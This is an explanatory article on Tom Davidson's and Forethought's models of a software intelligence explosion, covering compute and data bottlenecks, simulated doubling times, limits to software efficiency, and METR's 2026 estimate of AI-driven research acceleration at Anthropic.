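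Davidson concluded that compute was unlikely to block the early stages of an explosion but could well do so later. The formula only roughly supports this. With 1,000 times as much labour, the pace is about 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0. With 100,000 times as much, it is about 20 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 316 times if ρ is 0. The gap is smaller early on, but it is already a factor of three with 1,000 times the labour, and ASARA starts close to that level in the August paper, multiplying labour 900-fold.

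He was not very confident. In April he gave a "very tentative" 10–40% chance that software efficiency would improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In August he and Houlden gave about a 60% chance of a much smaller change, which only required progress to start accelerating. The August model also set ρ at zero, a value Davidson had called "likely a bit too high" in April.

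Compute can slow the loop even when ρ is zero and there is no ceiling. The August model gives labour and compute equal weight in research, and r is proportional to labour's share. If that share were a third instead of a half, the median r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8.

### Training new models takes time

Another objection is that a company must train each new generation of AI before using it, and training takes about three months. If training time never fell, progress could not keep accelerating for long. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms also shorten training. An algorithm twice as efficient can produce the same model in half the time.

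Retraining would slow the explosion because the company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to train models faster instead of making them more capable. When Davidson and Houlden added this slowdown to their August model, their main conclusions held. Fine-tuning and similar techniques also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

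Davidson's reply on compute relied partly on AI learning from small experiments, which is harder if the best ideas work only in large ones. Scale-dependent algorithms save proportionally more compute as training runs get bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example. Compared with an older design called the LSTM, the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 6 in runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. At the scale of its first use in 2017, the factor was probably about 91.

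Small experiments can fail to show such an advantage. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data made almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it cuts the compute needed for the largest runs by a factor of ten or more.

Much of the apparent progress in software may therefore come from a few ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper that the Forethought piece discusses, estimates that training efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that a few of these algorithms may account for much of the measured gain.

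Davidson discussed the problem briefly in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* in September 2026. He wrote that if holding training compute constant made software progress half as fast, it would halve r, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. He classed this as a compute bottleneck, so the article's case against data bottlenecks does not address it.

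Halving the 2025 median for r from 1.2 to 0.6 puts it well below 1, the level above which progress accelerates. Halving the whole range lowers the chance that r is above 1 from about 58% to 27%.

But the estimate of 0.6 probably includes part of the problem twice. Davidson and Houlden had already reduced r from 3 to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger scales of hardware to exploit. Replacing that adjustment with a halving, and leaving the others unchanged, gives a median r of just over 1, which makes acceleration about as likely as not.

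The evidence is also narrow, because the figures measure how well models predict text in their first stage of training, and nobody has a comparable measurement for the later training that taught them to reason. Larger training runs might make new kinds of algorithms available. If so, an explosion that began after more years of chip growth could have more room for improvement than past trends suggest.

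Davidson discussed the subject again in November 2026 with James Tillman, another Forethought researcher, in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). They talked about what scale-dependent algorithms would mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. They also discussed the case for publishing data that AI companies currently keep private and that could settle such questions.

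That same month, some of this private data made Davidson think an explosion was more likely. The nonprofit evaluator METR had reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the effect was much larger than he had expected. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treated this as strong evidence that full automation of AI research was closer and moderate evidence that progress would accelerate afterwards.

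### Chips and factories

AI progress could still accelerate even if the software loop proved too weak. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two further feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the earlier loops included |
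|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% |

AI would probably take over software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies already have data on how their own staff do it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice and its experiments are physical. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots, which have developed relatively slowly.

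The slower loops are more likely to accelerate progress. Historically, each doubling of research effort on computing hardware has led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. That figure would be lower if researchers' thinking increased but their equipment did not, but it would probably stay above 1. Chip production would resemble the growth loop in Davidson's June 2021 report, with robots building more and better robots, as long as raw materials do not run short. This would lead to an industrial explosion, in which factories, machines and energy supplies multiply along with the chips.

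These percentages are very rough, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Taken at face value, they imply that if software alone is not enough, there is a 50% chance that adding improvements in chip technology would be enough, and an 80% chance if chip production also expanded. Acceleration that depended on new factories would begin much more gradually, perhaps at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024.

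If none of the loops is strong enough, companies can still buy more chips. Davidson attributes about half of recent AI progress to growth in compute, so AI would keep improving even if software research slowed. But steady growth in compute cannot make progress accelerate by itself. AI would also have to speed up that growth.

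## How fast, how large and how soon does he expect the acceleration to be?

Even if r starts above 1, software progress might speed up only briefly. The amount of progress in a year also depends on how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over, and on how much room for improvement is left. In an August 2025 Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden combine these factors in a simulation. It starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, compute stays fixed and AI improves its own software.

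### How big is the first jump?

Davidson and Houlden drew on several estimates of the initial speed-up. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that AI progress as a whole would become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Software accounts for about half of that progress, so Davidson and Houlden read this as a tenfold speed-up in software. The researchers' answers about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a 28-fold speed-up. Interviews for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, implied a 21-fold speed-up.

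A simple economic formula gives a speed-up of about 15 times, which is the product of the gains from faster researchers and from more of them. If labour and compute matter equally, researchers who think 30 times as fast raise the pace by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less because they get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it raises the pace by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8.

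They chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. By the time AI could do all the research, weaker systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements.

### A typical run

Forethought's simulation assumes that software had recently been doubling every three months. This is twice as fast as their figure for training efficiency, because smarter AI counts for more than extra copies. After each doubling, the time for the next one changes as follows:

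next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1))

The 0.3 measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2^0.3, an increase of only 23%.

With the median inputs, the first doubling takes three months divided by 8, or about 11 days. The next is slightly shorter because r starts at 1.2. But each doubling brings software closer to its limits, so the model lowers r by the same amount each time until r reaches zero.

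The median distance to those limits is 11 years of AI progress at the recent pace, which equals 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, a sixth of the way from 1.2 to zero, so the acceleration ends after about 15 doublings.

| Doublings so far | r | Time for the next doubling | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 11 days | 0 |
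| 15 | 1.0 | 9 days | 5 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 12 days | 9 |
| 35 | 0.7 | 17 days | 12 |
| 49 | 0.5 | 94 days | 29 |

Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which would have taken nearly nine years at the old pace. The feedback loop adds surprisingly little, since a constant pace of one doubling every 11 days would have produced 32. In a typical run, the loop mostly sustains the initial speed-up for a while, and after about two and a half years software is back to doubling every three months.

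### How much progress in a year?

Software and compute normally each contribute half of AI progress, but the simulation holds compute fixed. Three years of AI progress in one year therefore requires six years of software progress. The nine years of software progress in the run above likewise amount to about four and a half years of AI progress.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. They advised readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. Rounded to one figure, the headline results are about 60% and 20% for one year, and 40% and 10% for four months.

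| AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. Six years of progress would be a million-fold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden used an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to suggest that this increase could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. They did not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how AI works.

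In a version of the model where AI's contribution builds up gradually over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson explained in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's paper that the increase came from changing the inputs. The main version already lowers r and the remaining room for improvement to allow for earlier AI help, so the gradual version removes those adjustments. With the same inputs, a gradual start makes the explosion slower.

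Another commenter asked why the model left out growth in compute, which would probably continue. Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make the later part of an explosion two to three times faster but would not prolong the explosion much, because progress slows fairly quickly once r falls below 1.

These forecasts fall between more and less dramatic ones. The *AI 2027* forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, worked from estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median *AI 2027* scenario. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms by more than one order of magnitude, whereas the typical run above passes four orders of magnitude in its first year.

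### How much better can software get?

The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Forethought's estimate starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training AI able to replace researchers would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap between AI and human learning at two to six orders of magnitude.

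They then asked how far software could go beyond the brain.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a system of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Time spent only on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer | 3 to 10 times |
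| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some of the gains might overlap, so they cut the upper end to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16.

A commenter on Forethought's paper asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, and worried that readers would mistake a formal model for strong evidence. Davidson agreed that the 3 to 30 range was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the size of each, and had others review the answers. He also accepted that a wider range would be reasonable and would make very dramatic explosions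 more likely.

But he rejected the claim that the paper contained no evidence about the size of an explosion. He argued that there was a good chance r was already below 1 and that, if not, it might well fall below 1 before software had improved by ten orders of magnitude. An improvement that large would exceed everything people had achieved in many fields of technology. He defended the simulation as a way to make his assumptions visible and let others change them. He did remove the word "exactly" from the paper's promise to estimate how big the explosion would be.

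Another commenter pointed out that the cost of transistors had fallen by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so gains of 14 orders of magnitude might not be absurd. Davidson replied that transistors had started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. But he raised his upper limit on gains beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16 and ran the model again. The 60% chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years' progress rose from roughly 15% to 25%.

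The largest gain in the table depends on a rule from research on the language model Chinchilla, which suggests training a model on about 20 pieces of data per parameter (adjustable number). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if it processes one per second. If the rule applied to brains, a much smaller brain with much more experience could do equally well with about 30,000 times less computation.

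In October 2026, Forethought revisited the August 2025 paper in a post, *Humans Are Not Chinchillas*. James Tillman discussed his doubts about the Chinchilla-based estimate with Davidson on Forethought's podcast the next month. On that estimate, the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. The Chinchilla rule comes from training language models, and Davidson and Houlden had warned that the best balance for a brain might be completely different.

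Dropping this gain altogether would move the final range only from 6–16 to 5–15, unless the remaining gains also overlap. The change is small because the other six gains multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, and Davidson and Houlden had already cut the upper figure from 14 to 10.

Another weakness is that the model treats making AI smarter as equivalent to adding some number of researchers. A commenter doubted that any number of ordinary people could match a superintelligent one. Davidson replied that the model also unrealistically assumes that adding researchers keeps helping without limit, and he hoped the errors would roughly cancel. His inputs implied that ten times the effective compute would make a researcher four times as productive. A rough check using other people's estimates gave 2.2 times, so he said he might have given smarter AI too much weight. That would make r too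 high.

### Where would the training data come from?

A commenter on Forethought's paper also asked how automated researchers would find more training data after AI companies had used most of the internet. Davidson called the lack of careful thinking about data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. Forethought published his fuller answer in September 2026.

He expects AI progress to go through three broad phases. First, companies keep scaling up until AI matches people at AI research. Then software improves rapidly inside a data centre. Finally, AI learns thousands of specific jobs across the economy.

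Davidson thinks data could significantly delay the end of the scaling phase. Companies have plenty of code to train on but much less data that shows good judgment about which experiments to run. If skills learned by trial and error don't transfer well to new tasks, companies may need to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of their work.

He accepts that two things would slow the explosion once it begins. One is what he calls a "paradigm tax". Today's AI can work with the transformer partly because people have written a huge number of tutorials, answers and programs that use it. A technique that AI had just invented would have no such material, and a few AI-written papers would not make up for that. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it invented itself.

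The other slowdown comes from data quality. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work and use existing software to build practice tasks. These sources can raise AI towards the level of the best people, but AI would have to create any better data itself, which takes more thought and compute. Davidson notes that the data in many areas is already close to that level, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

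He argues that these problems would make each step longer, but that each would still be shorter than the one before. For example, if successive steps would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months, making each one 50% longer gives 15, 12 and 9.6 months. This holds only if the problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If each generation needed a larger share of a fixed supply of compute to produce its training data, later steps would be delayed more and progress might not accelerate.

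Davidson would be surprised if the slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long. In the typical run above, doubling the time would cut the first year's gain from about four and a half years of AI progress to about two and a half, below the three-year mark in the headline forecast.

### Could AI then learn everyone else's job?

The case against rapid automation of the wider economy is that AI companies lack the data to train AI to do most jobs. Current systems need a huge number of examples, and much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside firms, which have good reason to keep it from a company that could sell the resulting AI to their competitors. AI companies advertise that they will never train on business customers' data.

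In Forethought's essay, Davidson answers that an explosion would produce AI that learns from as few examples as a person does. He distinguishes a trained system from the method that trained it. A program trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train a program to master either game. Human learning evolved long before anyone wrote or did mathematics, yet people can learn to do both. If AI researchers found a method that worked across very different digital tasks, he would expect it to work for other jobs too.

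Gathering the examples might then be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. To persuade firms to cooperate, an AI company could pay them more than their expected future profits, or train a system that only the firm supplying the data could use. Once one firm in an industry had adopted AI, its competitors would find it hard to avoid doing the same.

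He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. The new learning method is the least certain part of this guess, because he is unsure how much better language models have become at learning from limited data. He expects some mixture of improved training, artificial data and learning on the job to solve the problem, but the one-year guess depends on it. Distrust, employee resistance or legal barriers could also prevent firms from sharing their data.

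### When might it begin?

Forethought's simulation starts when AI takes over AI research, so it can't predict what year that will happen. Davidson and Houlden allowed for worse returns by 2030 but gave no probability for that date.

Davidson gave a looser indication on 28 October 2026, in a post under his name in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. The post is about how AI should handle conflicting duties, and it discusses "extremely capable and autonomous AI", including systems that could command an automated army corps. According to the post, such scenarios "may materialise within the next ten years". This presents them as a serious possibility by 2036, which is a much weaker claim than a median forecast. The description is also not a definition of AGI.

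A week later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the report that led Davidson to think full automation was closer. Others also reconsidered their dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

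METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. If software and compute had contributed equally before, and compute kept contributing at its old rate, software progress would have had to become three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. That is already within the 2- to 32-fold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expected after full automation, although people were still doing part of the research.

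This makes a large total speed-up more plausible, but some of that speed-up is arriving before the simulation begins, so the jump at full automation could be smaller. METR's figure can't show whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check.
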